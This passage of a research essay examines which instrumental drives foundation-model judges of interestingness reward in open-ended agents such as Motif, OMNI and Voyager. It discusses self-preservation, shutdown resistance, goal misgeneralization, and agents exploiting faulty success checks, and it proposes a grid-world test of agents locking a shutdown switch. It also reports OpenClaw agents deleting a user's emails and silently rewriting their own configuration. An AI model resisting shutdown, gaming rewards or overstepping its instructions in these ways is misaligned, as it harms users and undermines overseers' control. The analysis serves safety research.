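As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose *open-endedness with human feedback*, which follows the method developers use to train chatbots on people's preferences. The judge starts with the sense of interest it acquired in pretraining. People evaluate its judgments, developers fine-tune it on the corrections, and the cycle repeats as often as necessary. In the padding example, people would rate long, empty descriptions as boring, the retrained judge would stop rewarding length, and the generator would have to exploit another weakness or produce better ideas. Zhang and colleagues add that feedback could also teach the judge about unfamiliar skills or adapt it to a particular domain.

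They proposed this as future work, and it still seems to be untested. Two later systems, OMNI-EPIC and Automated Capability Discovery, use their judges without human correction.

A result from NetHack supports part of the idea. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues used a model as a judge to compare sequences of events, and this helped the agent only if the judge kept making comparisons during training. Those comparisons could correct an outdated reward, but only people, or a judge with different faults, could correct a mistaken preference in the judge itself.

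Collecting human ratings needn't be prohibitively expensive. If each rating cost the 25 cents that Lu and colleagues paid per task, fifteen ratings for each of 1,000 tasks would come to $3,750 before fees. Waiting for the ratings wouldn't slow OMNI-EPIC much, since it already spends about an hour training on each task.

Getting good ratings would be harder. To judge whether a task is *still* interesting, a person has to know what is already in the archive, and no one can keep thousands of tasks in mind. Showing each rater the nearest neighbours, as OMNI-EPIC does for GPT-4o, would help them spot near-duplicates but not notice that the whole archive is becoming dull. The algebra problem with no proper remainder also suggests that quick ratings can be unreliable. A generator trained on them would learn what looks interesting for a minute or so. Developers would also have to decide whether to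 collect ratings from the crowd or from the Olympiad contestants.

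## Which instrumental drives the judgments reward and which they leave out

A foundation model's judgments make some kinds of behaviour common in the agent and leave others rare. Matching that pattern to the instrumental drives that Omohundro and Bostrom describe takes interpretation, because the papers on these systems don't sort their results that way. Klissarov and colleagues describe Motif's agents as tending to explore and as playing in a way suited to survival, and the prompts in OMNI and Voyager include explicit requests for broad skills, resources and better tools. Tracing each behaviour to its source is also mostly inference.

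A preference for gold, for example, has four possible sources. The prompt may mention gold. The environment may make gold useful, or put it where any agent will walk over it. The pretraining text may include a lot of advice from players on getting gold. Or the developers may have instilled the preference when they fine-tuned the model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers can isolate the first two by changing the prompt or the environment and keeping everything else fixed. Separating pretraining from fine-tuning requires comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning, and Motif's judge was the chat version of Llama 2, which had undergone both.

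| Drive | System | Evidence | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | Motif | Opened doors and hidden passages score very highly | Pretraining or fine-tuning, since the prompt doesn't name them |
| Improving one's abilities | OMNI in BabyAI | The prompt defines interesting skills as preparation for new requests | Prompt |
| Resources | Voyager | The prompt's account of an interesting task begins with rare resources | Prompt and environment |
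| Resources | Motif | Agents collect twice as much gold when the prompt favours it | Prompt, for the increase |
| Better tools | Voyager | The bot moves from wooden tools to iron and once to diamond | Environment, with help from the prompt |
| Self-preservation | Motif | Agents outlive those trained on the game's score | Probably the way reward builds up, perhaps also pretraining |
| Self-preservation | OMNI in Crafter | The task list leaves out survival | The designers' changes to the environment |
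| Preserving one's goals | All three | No action in the environment affects the agent's goal | Environment |

### Skills that prepare the agent for other skills

OMNI's prompt for BabyAI comes closest to stating an instrumental drive. It defines interestingly different skills as a broad set that would prepare the agent for new requests or carry over to other environments. An agent with that aim should build abilities for goals it doesn't have yet, which is close to Omohundro's and Bostrom's reason for expecting agents to improve themselves. But Zhang and colleagues wrote the definition, so GPT-4's use of it reveals little about what GPT-4 would have called interesting without it.

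The examples in the same prompt are much narrower than the definition. In the first, the agent can already open doors and go to objects. Picking up an object counts as interesting because it is a new action, while going to an object and then opening a door counts as boring because it only combines known actions. In the second, a chain of five instructions counts as interesting because it includes putting one object next to another, which the agent hasn't learned. By this rule, a long chain of familiar actions is never interesting, although remembering and carrying out such a chain may be the kind of ability that transfers.

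The oracle that Zhang and colleagues built for BabyAI is simpler still. It counts only single-instruction tasks as interesting, on the grounds that an agent should learn the building blocks first. That rule suits a beginner, and their agents never advanced far enough to need a different one. The experiments also measured success only within BabyAI, so they don't show whether the skills prepared the agent for tasks elsewhere.

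### Opened doors and hidden passages

Motif gives better evidence about what a model contributes by itself. Klissarov and colleagues used the reward network trained on the default prompt's judgments to score held-out NetHack messages, and reported the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

| Kind of event | Among the highest scores | Among the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a way forward | Opening or kicking in a door, moving a boulder, finding a hidden door or passage, going downstairs | None |
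| Fighting | Killing a newt, gecko, grid bug or cave spider; a bite from a black naga hatchling | Missing, or taking a hit from, something the message calls only "it" |
| Possessions | A runed dagger, three gold pieces | Collapsing under a heavy load |
| The body | Feeling healthy, two offers of a corpse to eat | Feeling hungry or weak |
| Companions and bystanders | None | Kicking a kitten, kicking at a little dog, moving to attack a non-player character |

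The default prompt mentions killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs as ways to raise the score, so the high scores for kills and stairs can't show what the model would prefer without that guidance. Gold appears only once in the list of 22 high-scoring messages, at the end. Doors, boulders and hidden passages aren't in the prompt, yet they account for five of the 22, including the first two. Exploration is therefore the best candidate for a drive that came from the model.

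Klissarov and colleagues describe the door and passage messages as results of exploratory actions, and say people would intuitively prefer them too. But the scores are noisy. The message "It's a wall." has one of the highest scores, and it is hard to see what an agent gains from it.

A judge could also favor an opened door because it lets the agent reach more places, which raises the agent's empowerment, and not only because it gives the agent something new to see. An agent can gain information without empowerment, or empowerment without information. Reading a signpost gives it information but no new move, while finding a key that fits a familiar door gives it a new move even if it already knows what lies behind the door. Opening a door in NetHack usually provides both, so the ranking can't show which one the judge responds to.

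### Uncertainty and empowerment

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, examined uncertainty and empowerment separately. They compared language models with people in *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which the player combines elements to discover new ones. A player guided by uncertainty tries the combinations they know least about. A player guided by empowerment prefers elements likely to lead to many further combinations. If a player has never used pollen or metal, both are equally uncertain, but metal has higher empowerment because it probably combines with more elements.

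Pan and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. A language model processes its input through a series of layers called transformer blocks, and a sparse autoencoder separates the activity in a block into features that researchers can try to interpret. The earlier blocks represented uncertainty and the model's choice, and empowerment appeared only in later ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that the models choose too early for empowerment to influence the choice, and that this makes them explore less effectively. The order in which these quantities appear is only suggestive evidence of cause, but choosing too early would explain why a model picks the untried option over the useful one.

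If they are right, the problem should matter less for Motif's judge than for a model that plays the game. Motif's prompt has the judge write out background knowledge about NetHack and analyse both messages before it chooses. What the later blocks compute for one word can influence the words that follow, so the verdict doesn't depend on a single pass. OMNI's judge in Crafter had to write "True" or "False" straight after the name of each task, so it might favour tasks that are merely new over tasks that lead to many others. Nobody seems to have tested this, but running the same judge with and without written reasoning would take little compute.

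A model that rates exploration highly as a judge doesn't necessarily explore well itself. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) splits the reward an agent misses into reward it found but didn't collect and reward it never found. Of eleven models, only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost less reward to poor exploration than a random baseline did. The others, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the baseline or did worse. Models that scored low on a general test of knowledge and reasoning did worst.

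All eleven models are now old. The Claude Opus 4.7 agents that Cloos and colleagues left on an island explored widely without any task, although the settings are too different to compare directly. The gap between judging and acting may not matter for a system like Motif, where an agent trained with reinforcement learning does the exploring. It matters more for Voyager, where the same model must judge which tasks are interesting and write the programs to do them.

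### Resources and better tools

In Voyager's prompt, Wang and colleagues explain "novel and interesting" in one sentence that covers the drives for resources, better tools and information. As in BabyAI, people wrote these drives into the definition of interest.

Other parts of the prompt have the same effect. Until the bot has completed seven tasks, GPT-4 receives only a core inventory, which lists logs, planks, sticks, dirt, coal, a crafting table, a furnace, pickaxes, swords and axes. Nearly all of these are tools or things the bot needs to make them. The prompt also tells GPT-4 to have the bot put on better armour when it has some and open any chest with unknown contents.

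The prompt discourages hoarding, however. The bot may repeat a task only when it needs more resources for a harder one, so resources remain a means to something else, as in the theory. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent takes extra resources by default because they can never hurt. But in Voyager, each round of prompting used to gather more iron leaves one fewer for a new discovery.

Minecraft would probably produce much of this behaviour even under a neutral prompt. Its tools come in levels, from wood through stone and iron to diamond, and a player needs tools from one level to get materials for the next. Rewarding an agent for owning a variety of items will therefore push it through these levels. Kanitscheider and colleagues trained an agent with only learning progress and bonuses for new items, without a judge, and it still learned to obtain 82 kinds of item.

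The prompt still strongly influences which progression of tasks the agent follows. When Smyth and Suglia redefined an interesting task in VoyagerVision as a small step beyond what the bot had built before, GPT-4o proposed structures. But they also changed the aim of the whole prompt. A cleaner test would keep Voyager as it was and delete only the sentence about resources, tools and discovery, leaving GPT-4 to interpret "novel and interesting". If GPT-4 still proposed ores and pickaxes at the same rate, the sentence would have been unnecessary for producing those proposals.

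OMNI's results in Crafter can't show whether a model's judgments of interestingness favour acquiring resources and tools. The 15 tasks it lists as interesting are to collect six materials, place three objects and make six tools or weapons, so a judge choosing among them will mostly pick resources and tools whatever it finds interesting.

### What one sentence in the prompt can change

In Motif, Klissarov and colleagues ran something close to this deletion test. They removed the sentence about score, kills, gold and stairs from the prompt and used the shortened prompt as a baseline. They then added one of three instructions, which favoured agents that collect gold, go down the dungeon or fight, and ruled out the other two behaviours. The judge compared the same 500,000 pairs of messages each time, so apart from random variation between runs, any difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

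| Instruction | Change from the prompt with no instruction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favour gold | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
| Favour going down | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
| Favour combat | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

Agents trained with the combat instruction killed about 2.5 times as many monsters as agents trained without an instruction. The strength of a drive in the trained agent therefore depends heavily on a couple of sentences that anyone could write. The instruction to descend had a much weaker effect, perhaps because getting deeper takes fighting skill, which the instruction discouraged.

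The comparison measures the effect of the added sentences. It doesn't show that pretraining produced the rest, including the first 100 kills. Monsters attack whether or not the judge favors combat, and an agent that wanders around will pick up some gold. The prompt with no instruction also isn't neutral, because it still has the model recall the goal of NetHack before judging, and the system prompt still describes the model as a judge of good play and progress.

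The steered rewards show something close to instrumental convergence. For each instruction, Klissarov and colleagues listed the messages that rose furthest in the ranking compared with the baseline. Under the gold instruction, several were about gold, but the list also included "The door resists!" and "In what direction?", which they connect with trying to open a door. The same two messages rose under the instruction to descend. The two instructions have different goals and each forbids the other's, yet both raised the ranking of messages connected with doors. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that this happens under the gold instruction because the model associates doors with gold on the other side.

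The evidence for this is slight, since each list is short and shows only changes in rank, but it is the clearest sign in these experiments of a model ranking a means higher because of the end it might serve. The combat instruction shows that one sentence can also remove a restraint. Attacking a pet was among the lowest-scoring events under the default prompt, but a message about attacking the little dog was among those that rose most in rank when the prompt favoured fighting.

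### Why Motif's agents lived longer

Self-preservation is harder to trace, partly because OMNI's designers took it out, so the model never had to judge whether survival was interesting. Zhang and colleagues turned off Crafter's demands for food and defence. They also removed the actions for sleeping and planting so that the agent could concentrate on gathering and crafting. Collecting a drink and making three kinds of sword remained, though the agent no longer needed to drink or fight.

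If it had, OMNI's rule against repetition might have worked against survival. Eating once could count as a new skill, but an agent must eat repeatedly to stay alive, and the judge learns from its examples that repeats of a known task are boring.

Motif's experiments left NetHack's dangers in place. Agents trained only on the judged reward killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and stayed alive longer than agents trained on the game's score. The default prompt doesn't mention staying alive, so either the judgments reward survival directly or living longer gives the agent more chances to collect reward.

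Some evidence supports the first explanation. In two printed answers, Llama 2 includes avoiding death in the goal of NetHack, which it must have added from its own knowledge. When Klissarov and colleagues asked it about the game separately, it answered that death is permanent and that players must manage food, water and health. Not all language models have this knowledge; FLAN-T5 XXL, an older Google model, described NetHack as a first-person shooter. The scores are also consistent with this explanation, with health and food near the top and hunger and weakness near the bottom.

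But the top of the list also includes a bite from a black naga hatchling, which injures the agent. A fight with a named monster seems to raise an event's rank with the judge more than an injury lowers it.

Motif's threshold turns low scores into zero reward, so most of the judge's negative assessments never reach the agent. The judge can still encourage survival by rewarding the agent for eating, but it can hardly punish the agent for not eating.

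The same threshold strengthens the second explanation. With few negative rewards left, nearly every event either adds to the agent's total or leaves it unchanged, and death stops any further reward. The agent then has a reason to stay alive however the judge scores dying. Hiding in a corner or killing newts over and over isn't enough, because Motif quickly reduces the reward for repeated messages. To keep getting reward, the agent has to live long enough to meet new things and be strong enough to survive them.

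The chance to accumulate more reward by living longer can't fully explain why agents trained on the judged reward survived longer, since agents trained on the game's score also had that incentive and died sooner. The difference probably comes from how each reward is distributed across events. The score rewards an agent for reaching a new level and picking up the gold there, so a reckless dive can score well even if it ends in death. The judged reward gives smaller amounts for many different events, most of which the agent can find without going deeper. If so, the variety of the judge's preferences can explain the longer survival, even if the judge has no preference for survival itself.

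The behaviour of agents trained on both rewards is consistent with this. They used the fighting skills that the judged reward encourages, but gave up some of their lifespan to go deeper and collect more gold and points. An agent that treats survival as a means should make that trade when something else brings more reward, but an agent that values survival for itself might also make it for a large enough gain. The result therefore favours the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

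Klissarov and colleagues trained another agent with a reward of 1 for every message and no input from the language model. They used it as a baseline for the score, staircase and oracle tasks, but its lifespan could also help to decide the matter. If it lived about as long as Motif's agents, the judge's preferences would not be needed to explain their survival. If it died much sooner, the next step would be to give Motif's agents zero reward for messages about food and health and see whether they died earlier.

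An agent's survival also depends on which actions the environment allows. The standard version of the game had an action for eating but didn't let agents eat most of what they carried. Klissarov and colleagues added an action that eats a random item from the agent's pack. Without it, even a judge that strongly favored food would have had less influence on how long the agent lived.

### Sparing the pet

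A NetHack player starts with a pet that can kill monsters and pick things up. Agents trained on the score killed the pet in 99.4% of games, because killing it earns points and stops it from killing monsters the agent could have killed for points. Agents trained on Motif's judgment-based reward killed the pet in 33.4% of games and still scored higher.

Klissarov and colleagues take this as evidence that the judged reward captures a human intuition, since most players wouldn't kill their pet unless the game forced them to. The judge does score kicking a kitten near the bottom, but the threshold turns those low scores into zeros, so the agent received no penalty for cruelty. The pet may have been safer simply because the agent's reward left out the points that the game awards for killing it. The 33.4% figure also varied widely between runs, with a spread of 25 percentage points either way.

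The pet is the closest thing to a partner in these experiments, and keeping it alive is a modest case of the cooperation that Waser considered a convergent aim. It is unclear why the judge rates harming the pet poorly. Pretraining could explain it, since players write fondly about their pets, but so could fine-tuning on human preferences, which tends to make chat models respond negatively to cruelty.

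### Goals, shutdown and influence over others

None of these experiments reports an agent protecting its goals or resisting shutdown. In most cases, either the environment did not allow such behaviour or the designers had excluded it, so its absence does not show that a judge would rate it uninteresting.

Goal preservation goes unrewarded mostly because these environments give the agent no chance to practice it. In BabyAI, the agent's task arrives as text at the start of each episode, and in NetHack a program outside the game computes the reward. The agent can't change either of them, so it has nothing to protect, and the judge never sees a caption describing such an event. OMNI's kitchen is even more restrictive. GPT-4 has to define each task using eleven properties of objects in the room, such as whether they are open, sliced, dirty or hot. It couldn't have written a success check for a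 robot guarding its own instructions, even if it had found that task interesting.

Death is a rough counterpart to shutdown, but a monster isn't an operator with a reason to stop the agent, and nothing inside NetHack represents the decision to end training. In Voyager, even death matters little, because the bot returns with its possessions. Voyager's prompt also forbids GPT-4 to ask for a shelter, even at night, which removes one of the most obvious ways to stay safe. Wang and colleagues generally excluded building because the critic couldn't verify it from text, so they may not have had self-preservation in mind, but the rule has the same effect as a deliberate ban.

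Influence over others is a more mixed case. The kitchen and BabyAI contain nobody to influence. NetHack has pets and other characters, and the judge at least rated attacks on them unfavorably. Minecraft has villagers, but Voyager's prompt rules out trading, the main way players interact with them. Early runs on Cloos and colleagues' island let agents interact with other agents' runs. The model showed interest in doing so, and the designers then removed the option.

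These experiments therefore include no clear case in which a judge could have rewarded goal preservation, resistance to shutdown or power over others but did not. The absence of these drives from the results is weak evidence about what a judge would reward in a richer environment.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A small grid world with text captions would be enough to test which instrumental drives the judgments reward. The agent gathers food and materials. A caretaker sometimes walks to a switch that ends the episode, and can also use a terminal to replace the agent's assigned task. A worker will carry things for the agent in return for food. The agent can lock the switch room, lock the terminal room, or recruit the worker.

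Each of these acts needs a dull counterpart that takes the same number of steps, such as locking an empty cupboard. Their captions should also be the same length, since Motif's judge favoured longer messages. The shutdown test then has four stages, and the tests for the other two drives would follow the same pattern.

1. Reward an agent directly for locking the switch room. If it can't learn to do so, the environment or the learning method is the obstacle, and the judge's opinion is irrelevant.
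2. Have a judge choose between the captions for the switch room and the cupboard, without training any agent. With 400 comparisons in varied wording and order, the margin of error is about five percentage points.
3. Train agents on the judge's preferences, once with the designers' thresholds and exclusions and once without.
4. Repeat the training in a second world where the episode ends at the same moment whether or not the caretaker reaches the switch.

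The second stage should use the same model before and after fine-tuning, each with three prompts: one with no instruction, one that favours good play and one that favours interesting events. This gives six judges. A preference that changes with the prompt comes at least partly from the wording, and one that appears only after fine-tuning comes from fine-tuning. If the model shows a preference before fine-tuning and without instruction, pretraining is the likely source. A model without fine-tuning may need a few examples to learn the answer format. These should involve unrelated events, with no consistent pattern in which event is preferred.

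| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The agent can't learn to lock the switch room even for a direct reward | The environment or the learning method can't support the behaviour |
| The judge chooses the switch room about half the time | The judge ignores its significance |
| The judge chooses the cupboard much more often | The judge disfavours resisting shutdown |
| The agent locks the switch room only without the designers' exclusions | The designers had removed the behaviour |
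| The agent locks it only where this prolongs the episode | The agent resists shutdown as a means to more reward |
| The agent locks it equally often in both worlds, and more often than the cupboard | The judge's reward encourages the act for its own sake |

Ten runs for each of the six judges in each world makes 120 runs with the designers' exclusions and 120 without. The last two rows would also help explain why Motif's agents live so long, because they distinguish an agent that stays alive to collect more reward from one that a judge has rewarded for staying alive.

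## Whether trained agents adopt the judge's notion of interest

An agent trained with a judge that rewards opening doors may open many doors without having that as its goal. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, divide the problem into three levels. The ideal objective is what the designers hope to get, the explicit incentives are what the search rewards or selects for, and the agent incentives are what the resulting agent in effect pursues. Their main example is biological evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction. It gave people appetites that once served those ends, but people now use birth control, and in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more of them than starvation does.

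The agent's explicit incentives are the judge's verdicts, in whatever form training uses them. That form affects how much of the judge's preference the agent can adopt.

### Prompts, practice and reward

Voyager has no trained policy that could learn a preference. Its preference for rare resources and better tools is written in a sentence of GPT-4's prompt, and if someone replaces that sentence, the next task can follow the new one. The skill library still reflects the old preference, since a bot that has spent a hundred rounds on ores has many programs for mining and few for anything else, but those programs run only when a new task needs them. GPT-4 may also have preferences from its own training, which editing the prompt won't remove.

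A preference stored as text can also change unintentionally. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) cites two reports about OpenClaw, an autonomous software agent. In one, the agent was working in a user's email inbox with an instruction to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the earlier text and lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. In the other, the agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The agents that Cloos and colleagues left on an island are more vulnerable to such changes than Voyager, because they rewrite the notes that guide them, while Voyager's program supplies the same instructions for each task.

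Zhang and colleagues' OMNI trains a policy, but the agent earns its reward of 1 only for completing the assigned task. It never receives the judge's verdict, and it would lose reward if it did something more interesting instead. The judge affects the agent only by influencing which tasks it practices. Because nearly all of those tasks are interesting, the agent could in principle learn to do what they have in common rather than to follow instructions.

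The Crafter results are weak evidence against agents adopting the judge's notion of interest. OMNI's agents learned many of the boring tasks, so they could evidently do dull tasks when asked. But all those tasks were repeats of interesting ones, such as collecting several pieces of coal, and an agent that pursued coal regardless of its instructions could also have passed many of them.

In Motif, the judged reward adjusts the policy directly. After training, the agent uses neither Llama 2 nor the reward network to choose its actions, so deleting both would not change its behaviour. If training continued with a different reward, the behaviour might fade, perhaps quickly, as happened when Du and colleagues continued training ELLM's network on specific tasks.

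Even if the behaviour persists, it may not reflect the judge's preference. An agent that opens every door may do so out of fixed habit, to get the message that used to earn reward, or to reach new rooms, and its behaviour in an ordinary dungeon would look much the same in each case.

### Keys and chests

Researchers have studied this ambiguity as *goal misgeneralization*. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training reward was for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations.

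One experiment used a maze with keys and chests. The agent picked up any key it touched, and touching a chest while holding a key opened the chest and used up the key. Only opening a chest earned reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy.

Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio of keys to chests, so that half of the keys had no chest to open. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, which only delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. It had apparently learned to pursue keys, which had helped it get reward, as well as to open chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned reward.

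Doors in NetHack are like the keys in the maze, since both are useful mainly for reaching something else. But collecting keys earned no reward in the maze, whereas Motif rewards its agent for opening doors. If the agent keeps opening doors that lead nowhere, it has learned its reward correctly, but the reward is wrong. Langosco and colleagues call this *reward misspecification*. Such an agent scores well while doing the wrong thing, whereas an agent that misgeneralizes its goal scores badly on the reward it was trained on.

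Motif's agents could go wrong by adopting a mistaken preference from the judge or by learning a cruder substitute for a correct one. For example, if the judge favours anything that opens a way forward, an agent might learn to open doors and ignore hidden passages.

### How the choice of tasks affects the goal

More varied training makes goal misgeneralization less likely. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. A few unusual levels can therefore make a large difference, and in OMNI the judge helps decide which tasks are unusual.

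*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a reason to worry about rare tasks. It compares training for the highest average return with training for the lowest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. Suppose having the wrong goal lowers an agent's return by one point on one level in 10,000 and makes no difference on the others. The agent's average return falls by 0.0001, so training that comes very close to the best average can still leave it with the wrong goal. Its regret on that level is a full point, no matter how rare the level is.

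The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average performance, but not when it approximately minimizes worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly varied levels misgeneralized. Regret-based curricula were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

This is a difficulty for OMNI, which doesn't use regret and makes boring tasks extremely rare. If only a few boring tasks distinguish following instructions from doing something interesting, OMNI's filter removes most of the experience that would teach the agent the difference. This is an inference from the theory, because the 2025 experiments compared regret-based curricula with random variation, not with OMNI's filter.

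A language model's judgments might also help to correct the problem, as *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes. A judge that looked for situations in which two plausible goals call for different behavior would choose quite different tasks from one that looked for interesting ones.

### Removing the judge

The most direct test of what an agent has adopted is to remove the judge, change the environment so that interest and usefulness no longer coincide, and watch what the agent seeks. Klissarov and colleagues don't report such a test of Motif. They changed the reward and compared the resulting behaviour, but kept the agents in the kind of dungeon they had trained in. Du and colleagues came closer by moving ELLM's agents to specific tasks without the suggested goals, but they measured whether the agents succeeded, not what else they pursued.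 Someone may have tested another system this way, but the question is open for these agents.

For Motif, the test could start with an agent trained only on the judged reward. The researchers would freeze its policy, so that further reward could not change it, and put it in a dungeon where doors lead only to empty closets, while food and stairs lie beyond plain gaps in the walls. Each closet would need an opening that lets the agent see inside before it reaches the door. Otherwise, an agent that was merely exploring would have a good reason to look. The number of turns would be limited, so each door the agent tried would leave it fewer turns to reach the food and stairs.

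Interpreting the result would require comparing Motif's agent with one agent trained on the game's score and another trained on a flat reward of 1 for every message. If all three opened the useless doors equally often, the judge's preferences would not explain the behaviour. If Motif's agent opened many more, some effect of those preferences would have persisted without the judge. Hiding the text "The door opens." would then help to show whether the agent was seeking the message or the door.

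Researchers also have to distinguish the agent's choices from confusion. Langosco and colleagues do this by estimating how likely a path is to come from an agent pursuing some reward rather than from a "device", their term for a policy with no goal. In a small grid world, the method assigned a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent to a path that led to the wrong place, but only about 7% to a path that got stuck.

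The same reasoning can be used to decide how long the door test should run. Suppose an agent that pursues interest chooses the door over the gap 90% of the time, an agent that pursues usefulness does so 10% of the time, and an agent that chooses at random does so half the time. If the tested agent chooses the door in four of five trials, the results are 0.9⁴ × 0.1 / (0.1⁴ × 0.9) = 729 times as likely under interest as under usefulness, but only about twice as likely under interest as under random choice. If it chooses the door in 16 of 20 trials, the results are about 19 times as likely under interest as under random choice. A short test could therefore rule out a preference for useful things without distinguishing a preference for interesting things from random choice.

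Inspecting the reward network would be quicker, but it can't replace watching the agent. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the CoinRun level passable, and their agent went straight through it all 114 times it reached it. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin, so researchers could not have predicted its behavior from either the training reward or the agent's own estimates.

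### Can people keep up?

If agents do adopt something like the judge's preferences, it matters whether human interest is safe to pass on. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make a strong case for human guidance in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They call a system open-ended for a given observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. A series of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which could learn nothing from it, or for a superintelligent alien, which would find nothing new in it. Hughes and colleagues argue that human observers must take priority for safety, and that foundation models can guide the search because they have absorbed human notions of interestingness. Without such guidance, an open-ended system could endlessly produce results that its overseers can't understand or check.

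Sheth and colleagues use the same definition to argue that these systems are inherently hard to predict. If an observer stops learning at any point, the system will always go on to produce something that observer finds less predictable. Approving of a system's output today is therefore weak evidence of what it will produce next year. Their example is a system that makes mostly harmless scientific discoveries until one makes it possible to create a dangerous biological agent. They also warn that a model of interestingness may itself be misaligned with human values.

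The definition supports both arguments. Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be the expected error of an observer who has studied the first *t* results and tries to predict result number *T*. Then the system is

- novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later result with a larger error
- learnable if the error on any future result falls as *t* grows.

Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be an observer's error on result *T* after studying *t* results. Suppose that *L*(*t*, *T*) = *T* − *t* for one system and *T* − *t*/2 for another. Both systems are novel and learnable. After studying 99 results from the first system, the observer has an error of 1 on the hundredth, the same as on every earlier result. For the second system, the error is 50.5 and still growing, although the observer learns from every result. People could oversee the first system indefinitely, but they would keep falling further behind the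 second. Experiments would have to show which kind of system a foundation model's judgments produce.

The evidence is mixed. Repeated runs of Automated Capability Discovery produced similar collections of tasks, which suggests that the overall result of such a search can be predictable. But the agents on Cloos and colleagues' island started out identical and spent their time very differently. Ecoffet and colleagues found the same mixture in nature. Breeders can make foxes tame in 30 generations, so people can sometimes shape what an open-ended process has produced. But the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and didn't solve the problem they were introduced for.

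Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a fixed time, copying it into several runs with different random seeds, and measuring how far the copies diverge. Doing this with and without a judge would show whether human notions of interest make the search more predictable.

Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether an agent should adopt its training incentives. People evolved reason because it helped them survive and reproduce, then used it to pursue justice, art and other ends that evolution never selected for. An agent that went beyond a flawed judge might likewise do better than one that copied it. But the researchers accept that a very capable agent could pursue a trivial goal, and they leave open whether agents that outgrew their incentives would share human values.

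### Whether human restraint comes with human interest

Motif's agents killed their pet far less often than agents trained on NetHack's score, even though Motif's default prompt doesn't mention pets. This is the best evidence that agents can learn human restraint from a judge. Someone writing a reward by hand would have had to think of the pet in advance, and a richer environment would contain thousands of such cases. If a foundation model already encodes what most people would refuse to do, its judgments could cover cases that no designer listed.

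The main objection is that the restraint depends on the prompt, since the judge ranked the message "Really attack the little dog?" higher when given the combat instruction.

That change in ranking is limited evidence. NetHack displays the question before the attack, so any reward for the message doesn't depend on whether the agent then attacks. The message may also have stayed below Motif's threshold and earned nothing, since its new rank is unclear. Klissarov and colleagues don't report how often the combat agents killed their pets, which would be the most relevant figure.

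The evidence for restraint under the default prompt is also weaker than it looks. One of the lowest-scoring messages is the harmless "You swap places with your kitten", so the reward network may have learned to score many messages about pets poorly, whether or not they involve cruelty. Even a clear aversion to harming pets would not show that an interest in novelty leads to restraint, because Motif's judge was also asked about good play, and people find many dangerous things fascinating.

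The trained agent probably never learned to avoid harming the pet, because Motif's threshold removed any penalty for it. The agent may therefore stop sparing the pet if the environment changes. For example, if the pet began eating food that the agent needed, nothing in the agent's training would discourage it from killing the pet.

To test this, researchers could train one agent on Motif's usual reward and another on a version that keeps the negative scores, then remove the judge and make killing the pet useful. If only the second agent spared the pet, it would have learned a lasting restraint from the penalty. If both killed it, the restraint would have depended on the old environment. Training a third agent on the game's score without the points for killing pets would show how much of the original difference came from removing a bad incentive.

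Designers who want reliable restraint may therefore do better to specify it separately than to rely on a judge of interest for it. Sheth and colleagues suggest fixed rules, limits on how much each new result may differ from the last, and human checks on which results the system builds on. They don't want to restrict open-ended research in general, and they accept that it can improve safety by finding faults in other models. Their claim that speed, novelty and safety necessarily trade off, so that improving any two makes the third worse, seems too strong. Correcting a faulty success check, like the one that Motif's agents exploited by hallucinating, can make a system safer without making its results fewer or less original.

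Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a harder benchmark, in which the search must find good solutions to every problem on one list without ever finding a good solution to any on a second, forbidden list. A judge could help by recognising that a promising task is close to a forbidden one, but it would have to do so before the agent learned the task. A judge asked only what is interesting might well rate that task highly.
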